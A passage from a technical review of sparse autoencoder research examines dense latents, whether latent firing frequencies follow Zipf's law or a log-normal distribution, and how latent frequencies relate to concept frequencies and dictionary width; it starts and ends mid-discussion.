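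They tested this by steering the model as it continued the beginning of a text, once normally and once for each latent with that latent's direction added. Another language model then judged whether each continuation was more like the passages on which one latent had fired or those on which its partner had. When steering changed the judge's answer for the layer 13 pair, it did so in the expected direction 81.5% of the time.

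For the pairs with the best results, the judge found 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when it compared them with passages from the same text, and 53% to 80% when it compared them with passages from other texts. Latents with no fixed subject would produce this gap. But some of the gap is built into the comparison, because a continuation about a casino will resemble other passages about that casino more than passages about healthcare, whatever the latent means. Running the same test on ordinary sparse latents would show how much. Sun and colleagues also say they can't rule out that these latents represent some abstract property that people find hard to describe.

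If the context-binding account is right, automated scores like those of Smith and colleagues would underrate these latents, because the scores depend on finding one explanation that holds across texts. A direction the model uses consistently, but for a different subject each time, would score poorly and look like a candidate for removal.

The six tests account for less than half of the dense latents across all layers, but at layer 25 the entropy and initial-letter tests alone could account for up to 60%, depending on how much they overlap. The evidence that dense latents reflect the model is therefore strongest at layer 25, which is also where Sun and colleagues ran their removal experiment.

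### Dense latents in a much wider dictionary

In *Interpretable dense features*, a short note from April 2025, Brian Chen and Josh Batson of Anthropic examined the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. A cross-layer transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the outputs of the model's MLP layers instead of reconstructing its own input. They found a plausible interpretation for six of the ten, including latents for content words, newlines and commas.

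They were surprised to find interpretable dense latents in such a wide dictionary, where they might have expected each one to split into narrower latents. Because these latents remained, they suspect that all ten have an interpretable role. This goes further than the evidence, because a dense latent will survive in a wide dictionary if it lowers the training loss more efficiently than several narrow ones would, whether or not a person can interpret it.

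Chen and Batson found no antipodal pairs. The two latents with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible endings, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. They see no reason to expect such pairs, because a transcoder learns how the model transforms its activations, and opposite values of a variable need not have opposite effects. Antipodal pairs may therefore reflect how SAEs represent a variable more than how the model uses it.

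### Whether to keep the penalty

Sun and colleagues see their results as a challenge to frequency penalties, and propose SAE designs that reserve some capacity for dense subspaces. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind nevertheless trained all of the dictionaries in its next public collection with a frequency penalty, which prevented high-frequency latents from forming.

The best test would be to train SAEs with and without the penalty on the same activations and compare how they represent a variable known to be dense, such as position in the text. Neither group has published this comparison. If the penalised SAE replaces a pair of position latents with many latents that each cover a narrow range, it has split a real variable to meet a frequency target. If a few latents still recover position accurately and the obscure dense latents are gone, the penalty has done what Smith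 and colleagues hoped. Until this is tested, we can't infer from the lack of dense latents in Gemma Scope 2 whether the underlying models have dense features.

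## Do firing frequencies follow a power law?

Researchers disagree about the overall shape of the histogram, even for SAEs from the same laboratory. Gao and colleagues describe the logarithm of the firing frequency as approximately Gaussian, which would make the frequencies log-normal. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed SAEs that OpenAI had released with that work. He found that their frequencies typically follow Zipf's law, a power law best known from word counts. He ranked the latents from most to least frequent and fitted the curve

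p(r) = C / (r + β)ˢ

where r is a latent's rank, s is the rank exponent, C is a constant and β is a shift that flattens the curve at the top. For activations of the size found in GPT-2 small, s was about 1.0 and β about 6.8. The curve had an R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) of 0.982 overall and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, the latents fired less often than the curve predicts.

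Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a power law without a shift to three TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The exponents were between 1.00 and 1.20, with R² between 0.868 and 0.887. They also saw a steep drop among the rarest latents.

### From ranks to a histogram

In Ayonrinde's formula, the number of latents that fire at least as often as p is the rank at which the curve reaches p:

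N(p) = (C/p)^(1/s) − β

The number of latents between two frequencies is the difference between two values of N, so β cancels. Each tenfold range of frequencies contains 10^(1/s) times as many latents as the range above it, which is 10 times as many for s = 1 and about 7 times for s = 1.2. The shift β affects only where the histogram ends on the right.

A power law gives a histogram that rises steadily towards low frequencies and stops abruptly at the frequency of the rarest latent, whereas a log-normal gives one with a peak that falls off on both sides. The histograms of Gao and colleagues have such a peak, which moves to lower frequencies in wider dictionaries. This rules out a pure power law for those dictionaries as a whole, though their more frequent latents could still follow one.

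### A worked example

Take an SAE with k = 32 and a width of 32,768, and suppose that its latents follow the curve with s = 1 and β = 6.8. The frequencies must add up to L0, which fixes the constant:

C = 32 / Σᵣ 1/(r + 6.8) ≈ 32 / 8.41 ≈ 3.8

The top latent then fires on 3.8/7.8, or 49%, of tokens and the last one on 0.012%. Without the shift, C would be about 2.9 and the top latent would have to fire on 290% of tokens. So if s is 1, the frequency curve for this dictionary must flatten somewhat at the top, whatever the language model represents.

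The curve predicts that the three most frequent latents fire on 49%, 43% and 39% of tokens. The three most frequent latents that Gao and colleagues found across various SAEs on GPT-2 small fire on about 40%, 35% and 30%, so the predictions are somewhat high but close.

The next table compares this curve with a log-normal that has the same mean and a standard deviation of a factor of ten.

| Firing frequency | Latents under the power law | Latents under the log-normal |
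|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 31 | 26 |
| 1% to 10% | 340 | 480 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 3,400 | 3,500 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 29,000 | 10,300 |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 0 | 11,900 |
| Below 0.001% | 0 | 6,600 |

The power-law and log-normal distributions are similar at frequencies above 0.1% but very different below that. Between ranks 10 and 10,000, they differ by a factor of at most 1.7, while the frequencies themselves fall several hundredfold. On a log-log plot of frequency against rank, the log-normal curve bends, but the bend is easy to miss until the end of this range. Its local exponent is 0.76 at rank 100, 1.0 at rank 1,000 and 2.0 at rank 10,000.

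The choice of plot also affects which latents a reader notices. The 1,000 latents that fire most often take up two-thirds of a logarithmic rank axis but make up only 3% of all latents. In a histogram, they form a few short bars on the right. The part of the distribution that resembles a power law is therefore more prominent in a rank plot than in a histogram.

The limited sample is unlikely to have created the peak in Gao and colleagues' histograms. If their latents followed the curve in the example, even the rarest would have fired about 1,700 times in their 15 million tokens. If firings were independent, counting errors would be a few per cent, which is far too small to turn an abrupt edge into a broad hump.

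### Why R² cannot settle the question

An exact log-normal can also produce a high R². A straight line fitted to its log-log rank plot, with every latent weighted equally, has an R² of about 0.82. This value is the same for any mean and spread, because changing them only shifts or stretches the plot vertically. Excluding the rarest 5% of latents raises R² to about 0.87, and excluding the rarest 10% raises it to about 0.89.

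The values Peter and Søgaard report lie in this range. They counted firings over only 100,000 tokens, and their fit has to leave out latents that never fired, because zero has no logarithm. If they took those tokens in whole contexts of 512, the sample would cover only about 200 texts, which would make it easy to miss latents whose firings are clustered in a few texts. Their R² is therefore about as consistent with a log-normal that is missing some of its rare latents as with a power law that drops steeply at the end.

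Ayonrinde's values are harder to explain this way. If the frequencies in a dictionary of 32,768 latents were log-normal, a straight line fitted between ranks 100 and 20,000 would have an R² of about 0.95, compared with the 0.996 he reports. His fitted shift is also small, whereas a curve of this form needs a shift in the thousands to approximate the bend of a log-normal. This is reasonable evidence that the middle of his distribution is closer to a power law than to a log-normal.

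It depends, however, on whether R² was computed on the logarithms of the frequencies, which the paper does not specify. If R² was computed on the frequencies themselves, it mostly measures the fit for the latents that fire most often. In the worked example, the top 100 latents contribute 93% of the sum of squared frequencies, so a curve could fit most of the dictionary poorly and still have a high R².

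Statisticians have long criticised this use of R². *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* warns that fitting lines to logarithmic plots can produce gross errors. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) show that small samples from power-law, log-normal and exponential distributions can all look roughly straight on such a plot, and conclude that straightness is necessary but not sufficient for a power law.

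The estimated exponents are less of a concern. On artificial data with a known exponent of 2.5, Clauset and colleagues got estimates of 1.2 to 1.5 from lines fitted to histograms, but 2.49 to 2.57 from rank plots. Their exponent a describes how the number of items falls with size, and it equals 1 + 1/s, where s is the rank exponent. Peter and Søgaard's exponents may therefore be roughly right as average slopes, even if the frequencies don't follow a power law.

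### Tests that could settle it

Clauset and colleagues recommend a procedure that compares the distributions directly. Applied to firing frequencies, it would run as follows:

1. Choose a lowest frequency p₀ and estimate the exponent from the n latents above it by maximum likelihood: a = 1 + n / Σ ln(pᵢ/p₀).
2. Measure the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Keep the p₀ that makes this gap smallest.
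3. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit each one in the same way, and count how many have a larger gap than the real data. Reject the power law if at most 10% do.
4. Fit a log-normal to the same latents and add up the differences in log-likelihood, Σ [ln f₁(pᵢ) − ln f₂(pᵢ)], where f₁ is the power law and f₂ the log-normal. A sum well above zero favours the power law and one well below zero favours the log-normal. Vuong's test shows whether the sum is too far from zero to be due to chance.

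The procedure can be inconclusive. Clauset and colleagues applied it to 24 data sets that others had suspected of following power laws, and rejected the power law for seven. They could rule out the log-normal for only one, and generally found it extremely difficult to tell the two distributions apart. They found the power law truly convincing only for word frequencies in *Moby Dick*.

Having tens of thousands of latents in an SAE helps, but the choice of p₀ also matters. For *Moby Dick*, the procedure kept only the 2,958 most frequent of 18,855 distinct words. If it kept a similar share of an SAE's latents, it would test only the frequent ones, for which the two distributions are hardest to distinguish. To test all living latents, a researcher would have to set p₀ to the lowest frequency among them.

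The standard formula also needs two changes. Firing frequencies cannot exceed 1, so the fitted power law needs an upper limit, and Ayonrinde's shift provides one. Because the data are counts from a finite sample, a better likelihood would also treat each count as a random draw given the latent's true frequency and include latents that never fired in the sample.

None of the three descriptions includes such a test. Publishing the number of latents in each tenfold range of firing frequency would allow a simpler check. Under a power law with s = 1, the number grows about tenfold from each range to the next rarer one. In the log-normal example, it grows 18-fold, then 7-fold, 3-fold and 1.2-fold.

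### SAEs that do not fit the curve

The counts in Anthropic's 2024 comparison of sparsity rules allow a rough version of this check. With s = 1 and a shift of 6.8, the curve predicts that at least ten times as many latents fire on more than 0.1% of tokens as on more than 1%. For the TopK SAE with k = 50, it predicts a ratio of about 10, but the observed ratio was 31. The observed ratio was 53 for the TopK SAE with k = 20, 28 for the L1 SAE and 625 for the Gated SAE. A much larger shift could produce these higher ratios, so the counts don't rule out every power law, but they do show that the parameters from OpenAI's SAEs don't apply to all SAEs.

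*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a more extreme departure in one JumpReLU SAE on Pythia, a family of open language models. In this SAE, 10.18% of latents fire more than 90% of the time, compared with only a few in 10,000 in most of the SAEs the paper covers. A curve with s = 1 could fit that many nearly constant latents only if the shift were about nine-tenths of the dictionary's width, and even the rarest latent would then fire on nearly half of all tokens. The paper treats this SAE as pathological, so the result is better evidence of how far training can distort the distribution than of what a typical SAE looks like.

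In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a partial match to a power law in search models, which turn texts into vectors to find relevant documents. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and k = 16 on three such models and used the latents as a search vocabulary. For the model whose distribution they plotted, latent frequencies were roughly Zipfian, but there was a group of very common latents at the top, and the slope after it was gentler than for words. They give no statistic for the fit.

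Counting by passage could explain the group at the top. If a latent fires independently on 5% of tokens, it fires at least once in 95% of 60-token passages. Many latents with quite different firing frequencies would therefore fire in almost every passage, so a plot of passage counts cannot be compared directly with a plot of firing frequencies.

### Latents below the curve

Ayonrinde interprets the drop at the rare end as a training failure. He calls a latent "dying" if it is among the rarest 25% and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts for its rank. In the worked example, the curve predicts a frequency of 0.000127 for a latent at rank 30,000, so that latent would count as dying if its frequency were below 0.000076. He thinks such latents receive few gradient updates, so they become less useful and then fire even less often until they die.

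To prevent this, he adds an auxiliary loss that works like AuxK but applies to dying latents as well as dead ones. In the example, this loss would act on some latents whose frequency is several hundred times AuxK's cut-off of about 10⁻⁷.

The latents below the curve need help only if the curve is the right standard. If useful latents followed the log-normal in the table, more than half of them would fire on less than 0.01% of tokens even if nothing had gone wrong. Tracking individual latents through training would be more informative, because a dying latent should keep firing less often, while a rare but healthy one should settle at a stable frequency. Interpretability scores for the latents below the curve would also help.

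The fit improves during training. The frequencies drop away from the curve at around rank 3,000 in an untrained SAE, compared with 24,000 after training. Since even an untrained SAE fits the curve over roughly the first 3,000 ranks, a good fit there is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the frequencies of real features.

Ayonrinde speculates that latents with an early advantage receive more training and so become useful on more tokens, which would make the power law partly a result of training. He also suggests that latents may be Zipf-distributed for the same reason as words, in which case the distribution would depend more on the text.

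### Imposing a power law

Ayonrinde also tested the power law by building it into an SAE. His Feature Choice rule is TopK in reverse: each latent chooses the tokens on which it is strongest, up to a quota. For a batch of B tokens, the latent at rank i gets the quota

qᵢ = min(⌊N / (i + β)ˢ⌋, q_max)

where N is set so that the quotas would add up to kB without the rounding and the cap. He first trained SAEs with a rule like BatchTopK, which he calls Mutual Choice, along with AuxK and the loss for dying latents. He then fine-tuned them with Feature Choice and no auxiliary loss.

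The Zipf quotas recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than equal quotas. In these experiments, about 0.8% of latents were active on average, so equal quotas would require each latent to fire about 12 times in a batch of 1,536 tokens. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the Pile, so a latent that detects it would have about two suitable tokens in the batch and would have to fire on about ten others. A position latent that would otherwise fire on 40% of tokens would lose almost all of its firings.

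The result is good evidence that latents work better with unequal frequencies, but weak evidence about which unequal distribution is best. Log-normal quotas would also have given the position latent many firings and the Arabic latent few, and might have done as well or better. The fine-tuning started from SAEs whose frequencies had been free to become unequal, so the Zipf quotas probably required less change than equal ones. The loss for dying latents may also have moved those frequencies towards the Zipf curve before fine-tuning.

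Because of the cap, the imposed distribution was not always a pure power law either. The widest SAEs in these experiments have 24,576 latents, and 0.8% of those is about 197 active latents per token. With s = 1 and β = 6.8, the formula without the cap would assign 17 latents a firing frequency above 100%.

If a researcher imposes the quotas, the resulting histogram is not evidence for a power law. Neither is the absence of dead latents, which Ayonrinde reports at widths of up to 34 million, because a quota makes a latent fire whether or not it is useful. It would be more informative to train SAEs from scratch with several kinds of quota, including log-normal ones and power laws with different exponents, and compare their performance at the same L0.

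Other research has since assumed the power law. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, gives its features power-law frequencies by default and cites Ayonrinde's work as one reason. If an SAE trained on that data has power-law frequencies, this may only reflect how the benchmark generated the data.

### What depends on the exponent

Predictions of how many features a wider dictionary will find depend on the exponent. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models an SAE that divides its latents among features whose frequencies follow a power law with exponent s. Some features may have several dimensions. For example, a feature's values might lie on a circle, which the SAE could cover with many latents that each fire on a short arc. Suppose n latents reduce the loss on such a feature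 to n⁻ᵇ.

If b is greater than s − 1, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its width. If b is smaller, the number grows only as the width to the power (1 + b)/s, because covering common features more finely lowers the loss more than finding rare ones does. At s = 1.2, this slower growth occurs when b is below 0.2, but at s = 1 it cannot occur for any positive b. In a simulation with s = 1.5 and a single feature of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

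Michaud and colleagues say they do not know the true frequencies of features in language models, and the measured frequencies of latents are a poor substitute. If a feature occurs on 10% of tokens and an SAE represents it using 1,000 latents that fire one at a time, the histogram shows 1,000 latents that each fire on about 0.01% of tokens instead of one at 10%.

Their model also suggests that features and latents have different exponents. It predicts that the loss falls as the width to the power −(s − 1) when b is greater than s − 1, and as the width to the power −b otherwise. Gao and colleagues measured an exponent of −0.26 for the reconstruction error on GPT-2 small. In either case, the features' exponent s would have to be at least about 1.26, while Ayonrinde found about 1.0 for latents. The 1.26 is only a rough estimate because the model assumes that features don't overlap, but the gap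 is a reason not to infer the features' exponent from a plot of latents.

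## Do latents fire as often as concepts occur in text?

A latent fires as often as its concept occurs only if its misses and false alarms balance. Let q be the fraction of tokens on which the concept is present. The latent's recall R is the share of those tokens on which it fires, and its precision P is the share of its firings on which the concept is present. The tokens where both happen make up qR of the text and also pP of it, so

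p = qR / P

If a concept occurs on 0.01% of tokens, a latent that detects it with a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.8 fires on 0.00625% of tokens (0.01% × 0.5 / 0.8). The same formula with perfect recall gives the upper limit on the frequency of the Arabic-script latent in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

A latent can fire as often as its concept occurs and still detect it poorly. If its precision and recall are both 0.3, the two frequencies are equal, but 70% of its firings are wrong and it misses 70% of the concept's occurrences. Recall can be low because another latent fires on some of the concept's tokens instead, as in absorption, where a more specific latent fires in place of a general one.

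On the logarithmic axis of a histogram, the errors are shifts:

log p = log q + log R − log P

A latent with a recall of 0.5 misses half of its concept's occurrences, which shifts it left by 0.3 orders of magnitude on the frequency histogram. This shift is small compared with the histogram's range of six orders of magnitude. Errors of this size would blur the distribution of concept frequencies, but its overall shape would still be visible.

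Rare concepts are more of a problem, because false alarms can outnumber true firings even when the false alarm rate is very low. If the latent fires by mistake on a fraction φ of the tokens without the concept, then p = qR + (1 − q)φ. The table uses R = 0.5 and φ = 0.00001, or one false alarm per 100,000 such tokens.

| Concept frequency | Latent frequency | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 98% |
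| 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 33% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5% |

The last two concepts differ in frequency by a factor of 100, but their latents' firing rates differ by a factor of only 1.5. The low-frequency end of a histogram could therefore reflect the latents' false-alarm rates more than the concepts' frequencies.

Published interpretability scores are a poor source for R and P. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) used a language model to describe each of 540 latents and then predict from the description which examples activate it. On average, 85% of the examples predicted to activate a latent did so, and 64% of the examples that activated it had been predicted. If the description defines the concept, these figures are the latents' average recall and precision, respectively.

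But half of the test examples activated the latent, a far higher share than in ordinary text. The two scores imply that the descriptions also matched roughly 11% of the inactive examples. For a latent that fires in 1% of sentences, the described concept would occur in about 12% of sentences, and the latent would fire in only about 5% of those. Many of these misses would come from overly broad descriptions, so the latent's recall depends heavily on the wording of the description.

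### Which concepts get their own latent

*Scaling Monosemanticity* contains the most direct comparison between concepts and latents. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four families (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). They chose concepts whose names are single words with few other common meanings and vary widely in how often they occur. To look for a concept in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, they prompted the model with the concept's name and took the five latents in each dictionary that fired most strongly. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent from texts on which it fires, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

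This judgement was fairly strict. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists such as Richard Feynman would not count as a Feynman latent, while one for mid-20th-century physicists, *especially* Feynman, would barely count.

Each concept's frequency was measured by searching a sample resembling the SAE's training text for its name with a space on either side. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or not at all had none. Wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to have a latent was similar in all four families.

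In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. That threshold was about one in a million tokens for the narrowest dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the middle one and one in 12 million for the widest. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of living latents, the curves showing the chance of having a latent roughly coincided for the three dictionaries. They concluded that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would probably need a dictionary with about a billion living latents.

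The same pattern holds across four unrelated families and three dictionaries, which is good evidence that a concept's frequency strongly affects whether it gets a latent. But the study records whether a latent exists, not how often it fires, so it doesn't establish that the latent fires as often as the concept occurs. It also counts a latent for only part of a concept as a success, even though that latent's recall for the whole concept could be low.

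Latents near the threshold seem to fire more often than the names occur. In the widest dictionary, a latent that fired only once in 12 million tokens would have more than a 40% chance of never firing in the 10-million-token sample used to identify dead latents. L0 was at most just under 300, so the average living latent could fire up to 300 times as often as that.

One likely reason is that counting how often a name appears underestimates how often its concept occurs. Many of the country latents that Templeton and colleagues found fire on descriptions of a country as well as on its name, and many other latents respond to the same concept in several languages. Searching for a name can also overcount a concept, as with "lead", which usually doesn't refer to the metal. Measuring precision and recall for the latents in the study would show how much of the gap comes from undercounting concepts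 and how much from latents firing when the concept is absent.

The threshold also gives a rough estimate of how unequal the concepts' frequencies are. In the simplest case that Michaud and colleagues analyse, each feature is either present at a fixed strength or absent, and one latent reconstructs it perfectly. The best dictionary of N latents then covers the N most common features. If the features' frequencies follow a power law with exponent s, the rarest feature it covers has a frequency proportional to N⁻ˢ.

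The widest Claude dictionary has about 11 times as many living latents as the narrowest. The threshold should fall about 11-fold between them if s = 1, and about 21-fold if s = 1.26, the minimum that Gao and colleagues' reconstruction errors suggest. The overlap of the rescaled curves favours a value of s near 1, but a twofold mismatch might still look like a rough overlap on an axis that spans several powers of ten.

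The simple model also predicts that a concept has a latent exactly when its frequency is above the threshold. Instead, the observed chance that a concept has a latent rises gradually with log frequency. Some concepts may be missing because their features are weak, because the model represents them through combinations of other features, or because the explanation step did not identify their latents.

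Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on a mixture very similar to the one used to train Claude, so it is also unclear which dataset's frequencies matter. A rare element might lack a latent because the SAE seldom saw it, or because Claude had learned little about it.

### What happens when the text changes

The frequency of a latent on mixed text is an average over the parts of the mixture:

p = Σₖ wₖ pₖ

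where wₖ is the share of part k in the text and pₖ is the latent's frequency within it. This is arithmetic and holds for any fixed SAE whose latents respond to each token separately. Suppose a latent fires on 20% of Italian tokens and never elsewhere.

| Text used for counting | Share of Italian | Latent frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Italian only | 100% | 20% |
| Equal parts of 15 languages | 6.7% | 1.3% |
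| Mixture like the SAE's training sample | 3.7% | 0.74% |
| English only | 0% | 0 |

The 15 languages and the training sample come from Andrylie and colleagues, who looked for latents specific to one language. They used SAEs that EleutherAI had trained on the MLP outputs of all 16 layers of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, with 131,072 latents per layer and k = 32. They measured each latent's firing frequency separately in each language. They counted a latent as specific to a language if, in that language, it fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts, and if its frequency in every other language was less than half as high.

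Of about two million latents, 540 qualified. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the latents for one language, the model generally became worse at predicting text in that language, with much less effect on the others, though English was an exception.

The documents in the SAEs' training sample were 74% English, 8% German, 7% Spanish, 7% French and 4% Italian. All five languages had fewer latents of their own than the other ten languages in the study, such as Thai and Korean. This seems to contradict the finding in Claude that more common concepts are more likely to have a latent.

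The 10% cut-off could explain much of the difference. In a TopK SAE with k = 32, 32 latents fire on every token, whatever the language. If only 100 latents ever fire on Thai text, they fire on an average of 32% of Thai tokens, and many can pass the cut-off. If 10,000 latents fire on English text, their average is 0.32% of English tokens, and hardly any can pass. Andrylie and colleagues similarly suggest that English latents may be more fine-grained and so fire too rarely to pass. The other rule probably also excludes some latents for French, Spanish and Italian, because related languages share many latents.

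Two latents in the same bar of a frequency histogram can therefore differ greatly in how specific they are. If Thai made up 0.1% of a corpus, a latent that fires on 32% of Thai tokens would have an overall frequency of 0.032%. In a corpus that is 74% English, a latent for a narrow English topic would have the same overall frequency if it fired on 0.043% of English tokens.

Andrylie and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on equal amounts of each language might learn language-specific latents more evenly. They do not train one, and the study of Claude does not vary the training text either, so both results are correlations. A direct experiment would train several SAEs on text with, for example, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% Thai, using the same language model throughout so that its training data could not explain any differences. Measuring how often the latents fire on the same test text would separate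 the effect of SAE training from the effect of having more Thai in the text being measured. If a larger share of Thai in training leads the SAE to divide its firings among more Thai latents, those latents should fire less often on average.

### Latents as a search vocabulary

*Latent Terms* tests whether a latent's rarity is useful information. Clavié and colleagues scored documents using latents instead of words in BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare terms. The SAEs were trained only on general web text, not for search.

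On five test collections, latents from one search model averaged a ranking score of 0.582 out of 1 with BM25, but only 0.381 with a plain dot product, which ignores how rare each latent is. SPLADE-v3, a model trained specifically to represent texts as weighted words, scored higher with the dot product (0.568) than with BM25 (0.455). Clavié and colleagues attribute the difference to frequency distributions, since SPLADE's vocabulary lacks the very common terms that words and latents both have.

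That is plausible, but BM25 also differs from a dot product in limiting how much repeated firings can add to a score and in correcting for document length. Running BM25 without its rarity weights would show how much of the improvement depends on frequency.

In a separate test on one large collection, removing the 327 most common latents (1% of the dictionary) lowered the ranking score by 1.0%, removing the top 5% lowered it by 4.7%, and removing the top 10% lowered it by 8.3%. So the most common latents help little in finding the document a searcher wants, much like "the" and "of", but the next few thousand are useful. This is evidence that frequency relates to usefulness in a similar way for latents and words, although it doesn't show that any latent fires as often as a particular concept occurs.

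Clavié and colleagues also had a language model sort the latents into three kinds, and they agreed with all 500 of the labels they checked by hand. About a third of the latents were lexical, such as one for the word "bridge" in any context. A tenth responded to a narrow idea, such as buying, in several wordings, and most of the rest responded to a broad topic, such as archaeology or software development.

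### Do latents inherit their frequencies from words?

In most SAEs, a few latents fire very often and a great many fire rarely, which gives the frequency distribution a heavy tail. Word frequencies may explain this. If each latent fired on every occurrence of a different word and nowhere else, the latents would have the same frequency distribution as those words.

The lexical latents in *Latent Terms* could get their frequencies in this way. Most of the latents are topical, and their frequencies are less closely tied to word frequencies. The frequency of an archaeology latent, for example, depends on the combined frequency of many words and on how many of them activate it. Combining rare words into one latent would raise frequencies at the rare end, which might be why the frequency curve is less steep for latents than for words.

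Word frequencies cannot explain how often the most frequent latents fire. Ayonrinde quotes a fit to English words that has the same form as his curve for latents, with an exponent of 1 and a shift of 2.7 instead of 6.8. By that fit, the most common word in a vocabulary of 32,768 would make up about 3% of the text. The position latents in GPT-2 small fire at least ten times as often as that word would appear, and every token has a position.

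Ayonrinde offers a looser version of the argument, in which latents resemble words because both are units of meaning. He also notes that some concepts are more common in the world than others. Both suggestions give reason to expect unequal frequencies, but neither explains why the exponent should be near 1.

### A power law of learned skills

Another explanation starts from how language models improve with size. In 2023, Eric Michaud and three co-authors proposed that a model learns many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, which they called quanta, in order of how often each is useful. If these frequencies follow a power law, the model's loss also falls as a power law in its size. Michaud and colleagues apply similar reasoning to SAEs, with features in place of quanta.

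The model fits the finding that wider Claude dictionaries cover rarer concepts. However, it is an incomplete explanation of the heavy tail, because it assumes that the frequencies of skills or features follow a power law, without explaining why, and derives the scaling of the loss from that assumption.

Part of the tail could instead come from the dictionary, because an SAE can cover one common feature with many rare latents. Each of these latents fires only when the feature is present but misses most of its occurrences. Michaud and colleagues observed this in small L1 SAEs they trained on points around a circle.

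They are unsure how often this happens in language models. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra latents and did not cover the shape piece by piece. If features in language models vary in strength like this, this splitting may add little to the tail.

### General routes to Zipf's law

Zipf's law also appears in city sizes and in the activity of nerve cells, so the explanation might not be specific to language. Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2014), in *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data*, attribute the law to mixing groups with different typical frequencies.

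They define the energy of an item x as its rarity on a logarithmic scale, E = −ln P(x). Under Zipf's law, the number of items with energy near E is proportional to eᴱ, and each has a probability of e⁻ᴱ. These two factors cancel, so a word picked at random from running text is equally likely to come from any level of rarity. Similarly, if an SAE's latents follow Zipf's law, every tenfold range of firing frequency contributes the same amount to L0.

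Words cover this wide range because they belong to different parts of speech. English has a few determiners, such as "the" and "this", which are all common, and a great many nouns, most of which are rare. Each part of speech covers a fairly narrow range, and Zipf's law appears only when they are combined. Differences between parts of speech account for 58% of the variance in energy.

Aitchison and colleagues show that such mixing almost always produces Zipf's law when each observation has many components. In their example, each observation is the pattern of which of 30 mouse retinal cells fired during a 20-millisecond window. A flashing light makes the cells' firing rates rise and fall together. When the rates are low, a few patterns recur often, and when they are high, the cells produce many different patterns that are each rare. Across all windows, the pattern frequencies follow Zipf's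 law.

In an SAE, the equivalent of such a pattern is the full set of latents active on a token, so the result is about how often whole sets recur, not how often each latent fires. In one of the paper's simplest models, all units fire with the same probability z, which changes from one observation to the next. The units' long-run frequencies are identical, so a histogram of them would be a single spike, yet the patterns approach Zipf's law when the units differ slightly. In the retina data, the number of active cells explains 95% of the variance, but the equivalent number hardly varies in a TopK SAE, where almost every token has k active latents.

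The simpler argument about words does apply to single latents, because each firing belongs to one latent, just as each place in a text holds one word. Latents for position, for common words and for rare names probably have very different typical frequencies, so mixing them gives a broad distribution even if each kind covers a narrow range. But a broad distribution is Zipfian only if each tenfold range of frequency accounts for a similar number of firings, and the theorem about patterns gives no reason to expect this of individual latents.

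Zipf's law can arise even in meaningless text. Aitchison and colleagues discuss words typed at random, where every key, including the space bar, is equally likely. With 26 letters, each additional letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer and the number of possible words 26 times larger, so word frequencies come very close to Zipf's law. They reject this as an explanation of real language because it wrongly predicts that each part of speech follows the law separately.

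A hierarchy of concepts would work similarly. If a concept on 10% of tokens divides into ten equally common kinds, and each of those divides into ten more, there is one concept at 10%, ten at 1% and 100 at 0.1%. This gives an exponent of about 1 whatever the concepts are. If the kinds differ randomly in frequency, the log frequency of a concept several levels down is a sum of random terms, so the frequencies of concepts at the same level would be roughly log-normal. The same kind of process could therefore produce either of the shapes that researchers have reported for SAEs.

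Plotting the firing frequencies of each kind of latent separately, as Aitchison and colleagues did with parts of speech, would help choose between these explanations. Clavié and colleagues already have labels for every latent in one dictionary, but they report only the number of latents of each kind. If the lexical latents match the frequencies of their words and the topical latents have a different distribution, words probably account for part of the tail. If every kind has a similar heavy tail, a more likely explanation is a process that acts on all latents, such as repeated division into narrower concepts.

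## What happens to the frequencies when the dictionary is made wider?

Latents in a wider dictionary fire less often on average, so the frequency histogram shifts to the left. Bricken and colleagues trained L1 SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on their one-layer model, and found more features and rarer ones as the width grew. In the TopK SAEs of Gao and colleagues, the peak of the histogram also moved to lower frequencies. Llama Scope reports the same shift between its two dictionary widths.

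Bricken and colleagues took the rarer latents in wider dictionaries as a sign that they had not yet found all the features in their model. That follows only if the new latents represent features that the narrower dictionaries missed. Some of the drop in frequency would happen whatever the new latents represent, and some may come from latents that split features already found into more specific ones.

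### How much of the shift is arithmetic?

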